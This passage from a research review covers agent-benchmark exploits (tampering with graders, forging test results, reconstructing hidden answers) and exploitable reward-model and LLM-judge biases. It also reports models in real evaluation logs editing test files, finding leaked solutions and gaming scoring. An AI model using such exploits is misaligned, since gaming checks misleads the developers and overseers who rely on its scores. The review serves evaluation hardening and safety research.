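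BenchJack also hacked nearly all the tasks in FrontierSWE, SkillsBench and NetArena, which appear in neither the earlier audit nor that catalogue. This supports the claim that the flaw recurs, although FrontierSWE and SkillsBench run on the same evaluation framework, so they are not fully separate cases. People have also found this sort of flaw in other benchmarks without using BenchJack. According to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, SWE-Lancer stored its test files where an agent could overwrite them.

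### Counting flaws and counting tasks

Most of the flaws BenchJack found affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Isolation failures were relatively few, but they tended to expose all the tasks, because a benchmark usually runs every task through the same scoring program. Logic gaps and code-execution flaws were more common but often needed a separate exploit for each task.

Suppose a benchmark of 500 tasks has 30 logic errors, each in a different task, and one isolation failure that exposes every task. The logic errors make up 97% of the flaws but expose only 6% of the tasks. If a developer fixed all 30 but left the isolation failure, an agent could still fake every result.

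The classes therefore rank differently by number of flaws than by number of benchmarks affected. The classes with the most flaws were shipped answers, code execution, logic gaps and trust in untrusted output. But in six of the ten benchmarks, a main exploit relied on isolation failures or trust in untrusted output. Counting successful exploit runs can give a third ranking. In *Terminal Wrench*, where the models could not read the grading code, runs with hollow implementations far outnumbered runs that replaced system tools or libraries.

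When tasks share scoring code, a flaw in that code can affect all of them, and so can a fix. All the basic tasks in KernelBench, a benchmark for writing faster programs for graphics chips, use one scoring program. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, had AI agents repair these tasks in parallel and share their fixes. The final grader for one task consisted entirely of code written during repairs to 13 other tasks. Because the tasks share a scoring program, finding an exploit that works on 100 of them is weaker evidence that the flaw recurs than finding it in 100 separately written graders.

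BenchJack's classes also overlap. Wang and colleagues use the SWE-bench Verified exploit as their example of an isolation failure, but their main table puts that benchmark under trust in untrusted output, and their detailed account of the exploit adds a logic gap. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reduces this problem by recording three things separately: the weakness in the benchmark, how actively the agent used it, and the narrowest part that needs fixing. Its scheme also covers failures in which the agent does nothing wrong, such as when a grader gives credit for an empty file.

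### Why patches fail in a shared environment

Wang and colleagues tested whether patching the benchmarks would remove the flaws. They gave a second coding agent the exploit and the list of flaws for each benchmark, and it patched the code. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working, but when the team ran BenchJack again on the patched versions, it found a new exploit for every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tasks hacked originally | Tasks hacked in the fresh audit after patching |
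|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |

The patches cut the hack rate by more than half on only the first four benchmarks. On eight of the ten, the researchers assigned the remaining weakness to at least one of the classes that had originally made the benchmark hackable. This is fairly strong evidence that the same kinds of weakness persist after patching, though the classes are broad, which makes a match more likely.

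When an agent shares an environment with the grader, a patch blocks only the forms of tampering its author thought of. The patch for Terminal-Bench marked genuine test output with a secret random code so the grader could ignore anything outside the marks. But the agent had administrator rights in the same container and could replace the program that ran the tests, so its forged results appeared inside the marks. The patch for SkillsBench deleted suspicious files below a certain size, and the new exploit used bigger files.

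According to Wang and colleagues, the best predictor of whether a repair held was whether the grader's data came from a process, user account or container separate from the agent's. SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified are roughly comparable, since both run a project's tests on an agent's patch. The repair to Pro moved the program that interprets test results out of the agent's container, made the working files read-only and cut off the network. The fresh audit found hacks for 23% of Pro's tasks, compared with 80% of Verified's. All the hacked Pro tasks were in Python projects, where the agent's code could still forge the log that the outside program interpreted.

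Isolation can't help if the answers are available elsewhere. MLE-bench uses past machine-learning competitions. Its patch removed the private answers from the agent's container, but the fresh audit reconstructed them from the public competition data and again beat 74 of the 75 competitions.

The team then ran three rounds of auditing and patching on the four benchmarks that had responded best to the first patch. The hack rate fell below 10% on all four and reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld, though zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits. The team chose these four for their good response, so the results are weak evidence about the other six.

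### Separating the grader before patching it

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) first moves the trust boundary by giving the grader a separate container and copying in only the files the task is supposed to produce. One AI agent then looks for exploits while another repairs the grader, for up to 15 rounds. A repair takes effect only if it passes a review, still accepts known good solutions and lets a fresh agent solve the task honestly.

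GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, did this work on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The stronger Claude Opus 5 then attacked each task three times under each condition. The table shows the share of attempts that passed and that an LLM judged to be real hacks.

| What the attacker received | Original benchmark | After separation | After separation and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and an instruction to cheat | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
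| Also a list of eight published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Also the grading code, but no list | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation accounts for about 70% of the fall from 69.9% to 12.1%. The repairs did little harm to honest work, whose success rate went from 93.1% to 91.2%. When Zeng and colleagues left out the checks on each repair, that rate fell to 71.2%.

Repeated patching worked poorly against known exploits when the graders stayed in the agent's container. All eight exploits on the list interfere with the tools or files used for grading, and they still succeeded 82.0% of the time after the researchers patched the graders. Zhong and colleagues had used an earlier version of the method that did not begin by separating the grader from the agent. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, with a different model attacking, it reduced the success rate of published exploits only from 50% to 39%.

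Separation also made the list out of date. Opus 5 then did worse with the list than without it, perhaps because it spent time on attacks that no longer worked.

An attacker who could read the grading code was much harder to stop. Separation barely affected these attacks at first, and after all the repairs Opus 5 still found an exploit for 71.6% of tasks within three attempts. Some early attacks used files that the initial separation had let through too freely, while others exploited the checks themselves. Logic errors may therefore be far more common than BenchJack counted, since an auditor who can fake every result through one isolation failure has little reason to look for a separate error in each task.

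As the grader for one KernelBench task was repaired, the exploits shifted from tampering with the grader to using gaps in what it checked. The grader has to run the agent's program to measure its speed, so the two can't be fully separated. The first attacks altered or copied the saved reference answers, and the next one altered the reference program. Once repairs had blocked these, the attacker submitted a program that gave correct answers during the accuracy check and worthless ones during the speed test. After another repair, the next program computed one correct answer and reused it. The fifth repair supplied new inputs for every timed run, and the next three attacks failed.

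### Leaked answers and gamed graders

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, uses a much simpler division. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define two categories:

- *Solution contamination*: the model gets information that improperly reveals the solution, for example by finding a published answer online.
- *Grader gaming*: the model exploits a gap in the automated scoring to get a high score without doing the intended task.

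Solution contamination corresponds closely to BenchJack's "answers shipped with the test". Grader gaming covers most of the other classes, including weak tests and tampering with the scoring process. It therefore groups code that passes only because it recognises the test inputs, which better tests would prevent, with code that rewrites the test results, which can be prevented only by isolating the scoring process.

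CAISI's figures come from past evaluation runs in which nobody had told the models to cheat. An AI tool searched the transcripts, and people checked the successful cases it found, so the rates are lower bounds. Models succeeded through solution contamination in 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. They succeeded through grader gaming in 0.2% of logs on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents have to attack a server through a specified security hole. Some models overwhelmed the server instead of using that hole.

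Attempts were much more common than successes. CAISI reports that several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the scoring program restored the files before grading. BenchJack hacked all 500 tasks on the same benchmark through files that the program did not restore. The models in CAISI's logs, which date from 2025 or earlier, didn't find a way to use this flaw, though it was already there. In terms of exposure, the exploit's false-positive rate was close to 100% and the models' propensity to produce it was close to zero.

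The two categories also need different fixes. Restoring test files or adding hidden tests doesn't stop an agent from looking up the solution. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes moving coding evaluations entirely offline. CAISI's cybersecurity evaluations will still allow agents to install software and visit approved websites, because honest solutions often require both.

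## Why separately built graders share flaws

When two graders have the same flaw, the cause helps predict whether a third will have it. If both got the flaw from the same base model, a grader built on a different model may not have it. If they have it because they judge each answer in seconds, most other graders working that fast will probably have it too.

### From raters to reward models to judges

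A reward model learns from people's choices, including their bad ones. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) gave early evidence of what predicts those choices. The researchers used 23 features to describe pairs of answers from a set of human comparisons published by Anthropic, then fitted a regression to predict which answer people had picked. The regression was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be picked, but it conflicts with matching the user's beliefs whenever the user is wrong.

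*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined this question in three datasets and found a weaker pattern. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the effect varied by dataset, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looked for raters' preferences without deciding in advance what they might be. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a text's numerical representation into features that people can often name. In seven datasets, a small number of features explained most of the preference signal. An earlier workshop paper, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, put the number at five to ten across six datasets. If reward models learn mainly from a handful of features, their flaws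 should be fairly concentrated too.

Different groups of raters can have opposite preferences, though. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while the annotators of two other datasets disliked them. Users of LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content.

Reward models appear to pick up such differences. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI reward models, one trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew the company's policies. To find out what each rewarded, the team trained a language model to write grading instructions that would lead an LLM judge to the same choices. The instructions for the first reward model favoured a confident tone that confirmed the user's view, and concrete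 output even when it contained small mistakes. Those for the second penalised invented details and false claims of action, such as "email sent". However, the two groups also saw different prompts and answers, and the instructions matched the first reward model's choices only about 76% of the time.

There is less evidence for the last step, in which a chat model trained on a reward model's scores later serves as a judge and passes on the raters' habits. If this effect were strong, preference training should make judges' errors more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, trained three small open-weight models with GRPO, and the average correlation between their errors as judges fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The models were small and lightly trained, so the much heavier training of commercial chat models could still make their errors more alike.

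### Shared models and training data

Language models often make the same mistakes when answering questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. For 71 models on four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 open-weight models on questions that mostly had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

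Among the open-weight models, coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. But more accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Some of this agreement can arise without shared ancestry, because some wrong options are more attractive than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and that option was often an attractive one.

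A judge with no reference answer relies on its own knowledge, so it can mark a wrong answer correct if it would make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues simulated this by marking models' answers against those of a strong model. This inflated the accuracy of weaker models, especially ones from the strong model's company. A policy related to its judge may therefore earn reward for misconceptions they share, without searching for exploits.

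Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with real judges. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the team used a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and would pick the same wrong option 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is 0.42, where zero means no more agreement than chance. The full version of κ uses the probability each model gives to each option instead of only its top choice.

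Nine model judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the solutions. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for each model's accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama had scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

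Using judges from different companies doesn't reliably avoid shared errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests on RewardBench, strong commercial judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a strong commercial judge and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. The cause is unclear, and adjusting for question difficulty barely changed the result. Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, where errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

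Reward models can also share flaws that the raters' choices don't show. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of a small language model from scratch, changing only the random seed, then made five reward models from each copy, again varying the seed. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, but two from different copies disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 answers was best. When best-of-n sampling picked summaries by the average score of five such models, those summaries won 90% of comparisons with ordinary summaries, against 85.3% with a single reward model.

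But the policy still learned exploits that worked on the whole group during RL. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, so raters showed no obvious preference for them. After RL against the averaged score, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models give different scores to answers close to their training data but can all make the same error on answers far from it.

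### Too little time to check

Graders with nothing else in common may still share a flaw if none of them has the time or access for a proper check. Sodhi and colleagues studied a reward model trained on people's comparisons of how web pages look. It gave a higher score to a page with a better layout even though that page had broken buttons, which a rater would notice only by clicking them.

If this explanation is right, judges that reason before giving a verdict should be harder to fool. Some results from Zhou and colleagues fit this prediction. When they added misleading cues, three models that reason at length (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini) reversed 10% to 12% of their correct judgments, while Qwen2.5-7B reversed 27%. But Kimi-K2-Instruct, a large model that doesn't reason at length first, also reversed only 12%, and two recent Skywork reward models, which score an answer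 in one pass, reversed 11% on the cues that applied to them. Greater ability or better training data may therefore make up for a lack of reasoning.

In a closer comparison, Lukassen and colleagues studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. Two of these, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which the team also tested as an ordinary LLM judge. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance, while the two typed models changed 26 and 27 more. The difference could come from the lack of a written explanation, the extra training, or the different form of the request.

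### Copied code and copied habits

Graders can share a flaw because they share code, as the graders for the basic KernelBench tasks do. They can also share one because developers repeat a habit in code they write separately, such as running the grader in the agent's container. A repair to shared code can fix many graders at once, but developers have to repair separately written graders individually.

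Test writers share habits too, such as trying ordinary inputs and forgetting to test the year 2000. The risk of a shared error is greater when one language model writes both a program and its tests, because the same misreading of the task can end up in both.

### What a shared flaw does to a panel

Developers often combine several graders, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If three graders each accept 5% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, all three will accept only 0.0125% of wrong answers (0.05³).

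Now suppose 1% of ordinary wrong answers contain a cue that fools all three graders every time. Each grader still accepts 5% of wrong answers overall, and the graders' other errors are independent of each other. The last column shows what happens when a searcher puts the cue in every answer.

| Share of wrong answers accepted | Independent errors | One shared flaw | Shared flaw, cue in every answer |
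|---|---|---|---|
| By each grader | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| By a majority of the three | 0.7% | 1.5% | 100% |
| By all three | 0.0125% | 1.0% | 100% |

On ordinary answers, the shared flaw makes unanimous mistakes about 80 times as common, but the majority is still right 98.5% of the time. A developer who checked only the majority's accuracy could easily miss the flaw.

Real panels share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. About half of the shared errors came from wrongly answering "contradiction", which was the right label for only 16.5% of items. The panel's majority was right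 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

To summarise this kind of overlap, Kohli uses the effective number of independent votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a ρ of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges can't raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6, unless their errors are less correlated with the rest. *SynthAVE* also reports about 2.6 effective votes from 21 judges, although that panel still beat each of its members.

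Neither number measures how well a panel will resist a searcher. In the example with one shared flaw, a searcher who knows the cue can fool all three graders every time, even though ρ is only 0.19 and n_eff is about 2.2 out of a possible 3. Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

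Adding weaker judges can make a panel more diverse, but it doesn't always make the verdicts more accurate. In the same study, adding five small open-weight judges to six strong commercial ones raised n_eff from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just three of the commercial judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) reached 93.3%, although its n_eff was only 1.4.

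### Flaws that graders don't share

If raters' habits passed unchanged into LLM judges, people and judges would weigh features the same way. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) compared people with four open-weight judges on pairs of answers to scientific questions, 12,249 from the SciArena dataset and 169 from ResearchQA. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

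| Feature | People, SciArena | People, ResearchQA | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of sources cited | +1.8 | +11.7 | +5.2 to +7.5 on SciArena; clear for only two judges on ResearchQA |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 | −12.8 for Skywork and −2.1 for Llama on SciArena; no clear effect for the other two |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 | +5.9 to +11.2 for three judges on ResearchQA; negligible for Skywork |

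People and judges both favor answers with varied sources, but they differ on most other features. The judges also differ among themselves, most clearly on the number of citations. People's response to length changed between the datasets, which had different annotators and vote-collection methods. On ResearchQA, people marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list, but the judges showed no comparable penalty. These are correlations, and only the people could open the sources.

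Hou and colleagues also altered the reference lists. For all four judges, changing publication years to wrong past years hurt an answer more than changing them to future years, even though a future year is plainly impossible. The judges responded to changes in the references, but the size of the response didn't match how obvious the error was.

Lukassen and colleagues tested nine kinds of bias on eight typed decision models and seven LLM judges, five of them from 2026. They counted a judge as biased if a cue clearly changed over 5 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the prompt did.

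Emotional tone affected both types of judge. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Both types were also biased against a better answer with an invented citation. Other biases were much less evenly shared:

- The order of the answers biased all eight typed models but none of the 2026 LLM judges.
- A claimed majority biased five typed models, and a famous model's name biased three. Neither biased any 2026 LLM judge.
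- Padding the better answer biased all five 2026 LLM judges but only three typed models.

Among the typed models, the choice of cue explained 25% of the variation in how far their probabilities moved, while the choice of model explained only 1.4%. This is good evidence that biases recur within this type of grader, though at least five of the eight are built on Qwen models and so are partly related.

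The two types of grader also tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. After adjusting for other differences, Lukassen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the two types in how easily each prompt changed their verdicts. This may be because some items are hard for any model, or because the rewriting changed more than the intended cue. They note that only human judgments of the same items could separate these explanations.

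## Flaws that fit no familiar kind

Graders have flaws in common because they share raters, base models and time limits, but a reward model's flaws also depend a lot on chance. Where the preference data gives no guidance, the score may depend on quirks of the base model or on the random seed, as it did with Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models. If many flaws arise this way, each will be specific to one grader, and a list of flaws found in earlier graders won't include it.

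### How reward models score single words

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They therefore didn't have to guess which answers the models would score highly. The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

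Two models from the same developer scored words and text fragments very differently. One gave its highest scores to words like "LOVE", "wonder" and "sonder". The other ranked "freedom" first and the fragment ".life" sixth. The first model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the second gave them mostly to scraps of computer code.

The team also had all ten models rank the same list of more than 7,000 people, things and concepts from a public voting website. On average, two models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time (a Kendall's τ of 0.55, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one put "Sports bra" first and another put the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first, results nobody would have predicted from a list of known biases.

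Some of the differences are systematic, however. In a regression, the models' base model and their rank on a public benchmark explained 80% of the variation in how closely pairs of models agreed. The models also shared a serious flaw. They ranked "Black people" about 6,600th on average, while voters on the website ranked it about 200th. Christian and colleagues suspect that terms for minority groups appear too often in the rejected answers of training data meant to make models harmless. The models normally score full answers rather than single words, so these rankings may exaggerate how much they differ in practice.

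### A search that starts without a list

Wang and colleagues, whose measures R(A) and J(A) define a bias as something the reward model likes and a trusted judge dislikes, also built a pipeline to find such biases in full answers. It works in five steps:

1. *Sample.* Six open-weight models answer prompts on one topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. *Propose.* A language model reads several answers to the same prompt, along with their scores, and suggests attributes that might explain the differences. The researchers didn't mention reward-model biases, because the language model might then have recited the well-known ones.
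3. *Test.* Another model adds each attribute to existing answers to make counterfactual pairs, which the reward model and the judge then assess.
4. *Select and mutate.* The pipeline keeps the attributes that best combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge. A language model writes four variations of each, and the pipeline tests those in turn.
5. *Confirm.* The survivors go through a stricter test on held-out prompts with three different rewriting models. The researchers then remove duplicates and anything people wouldn't mind, and test the rest on prompts that no earlier step had used.

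The team ran this on Skywork-V2-8B with 20 topics, ranging from Python debugging to conspiracy theories. It produced 17 candidates in seven of the topics, and the final test confirmed ten. One was a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. Another was an opening sentence that promises objective analysis free of political bias. When users asked for help with unethical behaviour, the reward model gave higher scores to answers describing the mistakes that get people caught.

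The strangest confirmed bias was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The pipeline found it by accident, because one of the sampled answers contained a typo. The table shows the four steps that followed.

| Step | Attribute | Change in reward | How often the judge preferred the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
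| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two attributes lowered the reward, so they weren't biases. They presumably survived because the judge disfavored them so strongly, and then one of their variations happened to raise the reward. On the final test prompts, triple spaces raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriting model. With a gap of 1.2 points, the badly spaced answer has about a 77% chance of beating the normal one.

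Even someone who knew about this flaw would have trouble using it on other topics. Triple spaces raised the reward by 2.37 points when users wanted support for a conspiracy theory but lowered it by 3.68 when they wanted a workplace email. The effect was clearly positive on 11 of the 20 topics and clearly negative on seven.

### What the search can miss

To test whether the proposal step overlooks biases, Wang and colleagues planted some. They raised the reward for answers with one of three attributes (an opening like "Sure", section headers or lists), added random noise, and checked whether the language model suggested that attribute. It often did so even when the noise was much larger than the planted bias. It did worst when almost none or almost all of the sampled answers had the attribute, though each data point comes from only ten tries.

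The proposal step therefore can't be expected to find a bias towards a feature absent from the sampled answers. No sampled answer had triple spaces, so only the mutation step could have led to the discovery of a bias towards them.

The team also compared five rounds of testing and mutation with three rounds and with a single large round, testing 320 attributes per topic in each version. Five rounds gave the best results and one round the worst. But the researchers ran each version only once, and only six topics produced anything to compare, so this is weak evidence that repeated mutation helps. It fits the triple-space case, where the useful idea was a variation on two bad ones.

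The pipeline probably didn't miss any obvious and widespread bias, but nobody knows how many narrow ones remain. The 13 topics without a candidate could be free of biases, or the search could have failed there.

### Flaws that are hard to put into words

Triple spaces are easy to describe once someone has found them. Other flaws may have no short description. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. For each answer, they calculated

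Δs = s_m − median(s of the other models)

Here s_m is the average log-probability per byte that language model m assigns to the answer. A high Δs means the answer is more typical of m than of the other nine models in the comparison. The team then measured how Δs correlated with reward across 4,800 answers.

The average correlation, ignoring sign, was about 0.1 for each of the five reward models. But each reward model's correlations with some individual language models were 0.2 to 0.4 in size, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in how it ranked the answers. Some of this may be justified, because a language model with a recognisable style may also write better answers. If it is a flaw, all five reward models have it, but someone searching for flaws who knew this would still have to work out which styles a new grader rewards.

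Fein and colleagues also divide biases into simple and complex ones by how well they respond to the repair the team used on length, which erases a single direction in the reward model's activations. Length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list are simple, while agreement with the user and sensitivity to a model's style are complex. When the team tried to erase the direction for agreement, they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with right ones.

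The flaws that resist the simple repair are not always the unfamiliar ones. Agreement with the user is one of the best-known biases, yet it resists the repair. Position bias was long known in LLM judges, but the team knew of no earlier study of it in reward models, and the repair worked fairly well on it. An auditor can therefore use a list of known kinds to decide what to look for, but a flaw on the list may still be hard to fix.

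Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, skip descriptions altogether and search directly for texts that the reward model scores wrongly. To find bad answers that score too highly, they first train a policy on reversed preferences, so that it writes bad answers. At each point in the text, they take the policy's most likely next tokens and choose the one with the highest value of

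r + α log p

where r is the reward for the text so far with that token added, p is the probability the policy gives the token, and α sets how much fluency counts. To find good answers that score too low, they use a normally trained policy and steer it towards low rewards instead.

They compared their search with random edits and with a method that asks a language model to rewrite answers using a list of relevant attributes. Their search was clearly better at finding good answers that scored too low, but the other two methods also worked for finding bad answers that scored too high. Only the bad answers are exploits, so the experiment shows that a list misses many of a reward model's mistakes, but not that it misses many exploits.

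Retraining the reward model on the failures also made it more robust, on average, to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings, even though none of these had guided the search. Pathmanathan and Huang reported an average improvement of 35% to 45% in the version they published in 2026. Perhaps some of the unlisted failures have the same causes as familiar ones.

### New kinds or new names

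Two other tools for finding biases report long lists of discoveries. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) starts with seven known biases and uses them to induce mistakes in an LLM judge. The judge explains its wrong verdicts, and a second language model, the teacher, reads the explanations and names the biases behind them. The teacher then adds each proposed bias to the wrong answers in a test set of 620 pairs. The bias counts as real if the judge then makes more mistakes.

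This produced between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven small judges. The test is very lenient because any increase in the error rate counts. For Qwen3-8B, "moral licensing" qualified by raising it from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three answers.

Many of the names also overlap. The 14 biases for Qwen3-8B include length, elaboration, explanation, information, educational value and educational bias, which all seem to describe a preference for answers with more content. "Action bias" and "actionable information bias" look like another duplicate, and "formatting bias" is already well known. Only a few, such as a bias towards numbers, could plausibly be new.

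Lai and colleagues tested whether the altered answers fool judges mainly because they are longer. When they cut the answers back to their original length, error rates fell but stayed slightly above the starting level. For the Llama judge, the alterations raised the error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, and the cuts brought it back down to 27.9%. Lai and colleagues argue that length isn't the main reason, but the size of this drop suggests that the added text mattered a great deal. The cuts may have removed the biasing material along with the extra length, so this test can't separate their effects.

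In one experiment, the researchers replaced the seven starting biases with five social ones, such as gender and racial stereotypes. After one round, the method had found 12 biases in Qwen2.5-7B, including length, authority and "aesthetic bias", a preference for well-formatted answers. Almost none concerned social groups. The search started from social biases and still found the usual kinds, which is good evidence of regularity. The evidence would be stronger if the teacher's training data had included nothing about LLM judges, since the teacher may apply familiar names to whatever it finds.

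The biases also carry over to other judges. The researchers used ten biases from a judge with only 1.5 billion parameters to build a harder test set, and GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% on the original set to 74.7% on the new one. Part of that increase comes from keeping only cases that had already fooled another judge, Qwen3-32B.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to explain why a reward model preferred one answer to another. They test each explanation by checking whether adding the behaviour it describes to the losing answer raises that answer's score, and whether removing it from the winning answer lowers that answer's score. From 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, they identify six possible routes to reward hacking. The table applies each route to the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy" and gives the nearest familiar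 kind of flaw.

| Mechanism | Change to the answer | Nearest familiar kind |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the point in other words | Length |
| Scope broadening | Mentions other measures nobody asked about | Length |
| Contextual mirroring | Restates figures from the question | Length, or agreement with the user |
| Assertive decisiveness | Writes "should" instead of "can" | Confident tone |
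| Polished prestige style | Writes "anticipate an accuracy level" | Authority, loosely |
| Quantified uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" | None |

In the last case, an invented confidence range apparently raised the score, perhaps because it sounds precise. An auditor might expect any expression of doubt to lower the score, since all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised hedged answers.

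The ten confirmed biases in Skywork-V2-8B are harder to sort, though about six resemble familiar kinds. For example, the unsourced quotation makes a response seem authoritative, and praising a conspiracy theorist's vigilance is a way of agreeing with the user. Wang and colleagues followed up on the quotation by testing a broader attribute that they wrote themselves, invented detail that is false but not obviously so. Adding such detail raised the reward by 2.52 points, but the judge preferred the version with it only 15.6% of the time. The quotation bias was therefore probably one case of a much larger tendency to reward unsupported claims. Triple spaces and the advice on how people get caught do not resemble any familiar kind.

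Most of the discoveries are therefore more specific forms of old kinds, but a list of those kinds would have missed a minority. The exact share depends on how broadly the old kinds are defined, and "unsupported claims" is a broad one. The explanations that people or models can put into words also leave a lot out. Even after training, only 38% to 48% of the explanations that He and colleagues tested changed the reward as predicted in both directions. Some of those failures must come from clumsy rewriting, but others may come from preferences that nobody has managed to describe.

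### When odd flaws matter

Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that a flaw like triple spaces is harmless because a model in training will never write that way. If the policy never produces the text, the flaw's exposure is zero, however large the reward would be. An RL run also couldn't easily follow the pipeline's route from typos to triple spaces, because the first two steps lowered the reward. Lyu and colleagues' control runs, which never learned to exploit a judge that was very easy to fool, also support this possibility.

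This is a good reply for triple spaces, but not for all the unfamiliar flaws. Praise for the user's vigilance already appeared in 33% of the sampled answers on conspiracy theories. Unsourced quotations appeared in 1.6% of answers about made-up events. At that rate, about 12% of GRPO groups of eight would contain at least one such answer (1 − 0.984⁸), so training would soon have examples to reinforce.

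A pattern's absence from a sample is also weak reassurance. If it appears in none of 1,000 answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, and a training run may produce far more than 1,000 answers. A different policy may also produce the pattern at a different rate, especially if its fine-tuning data contains it.

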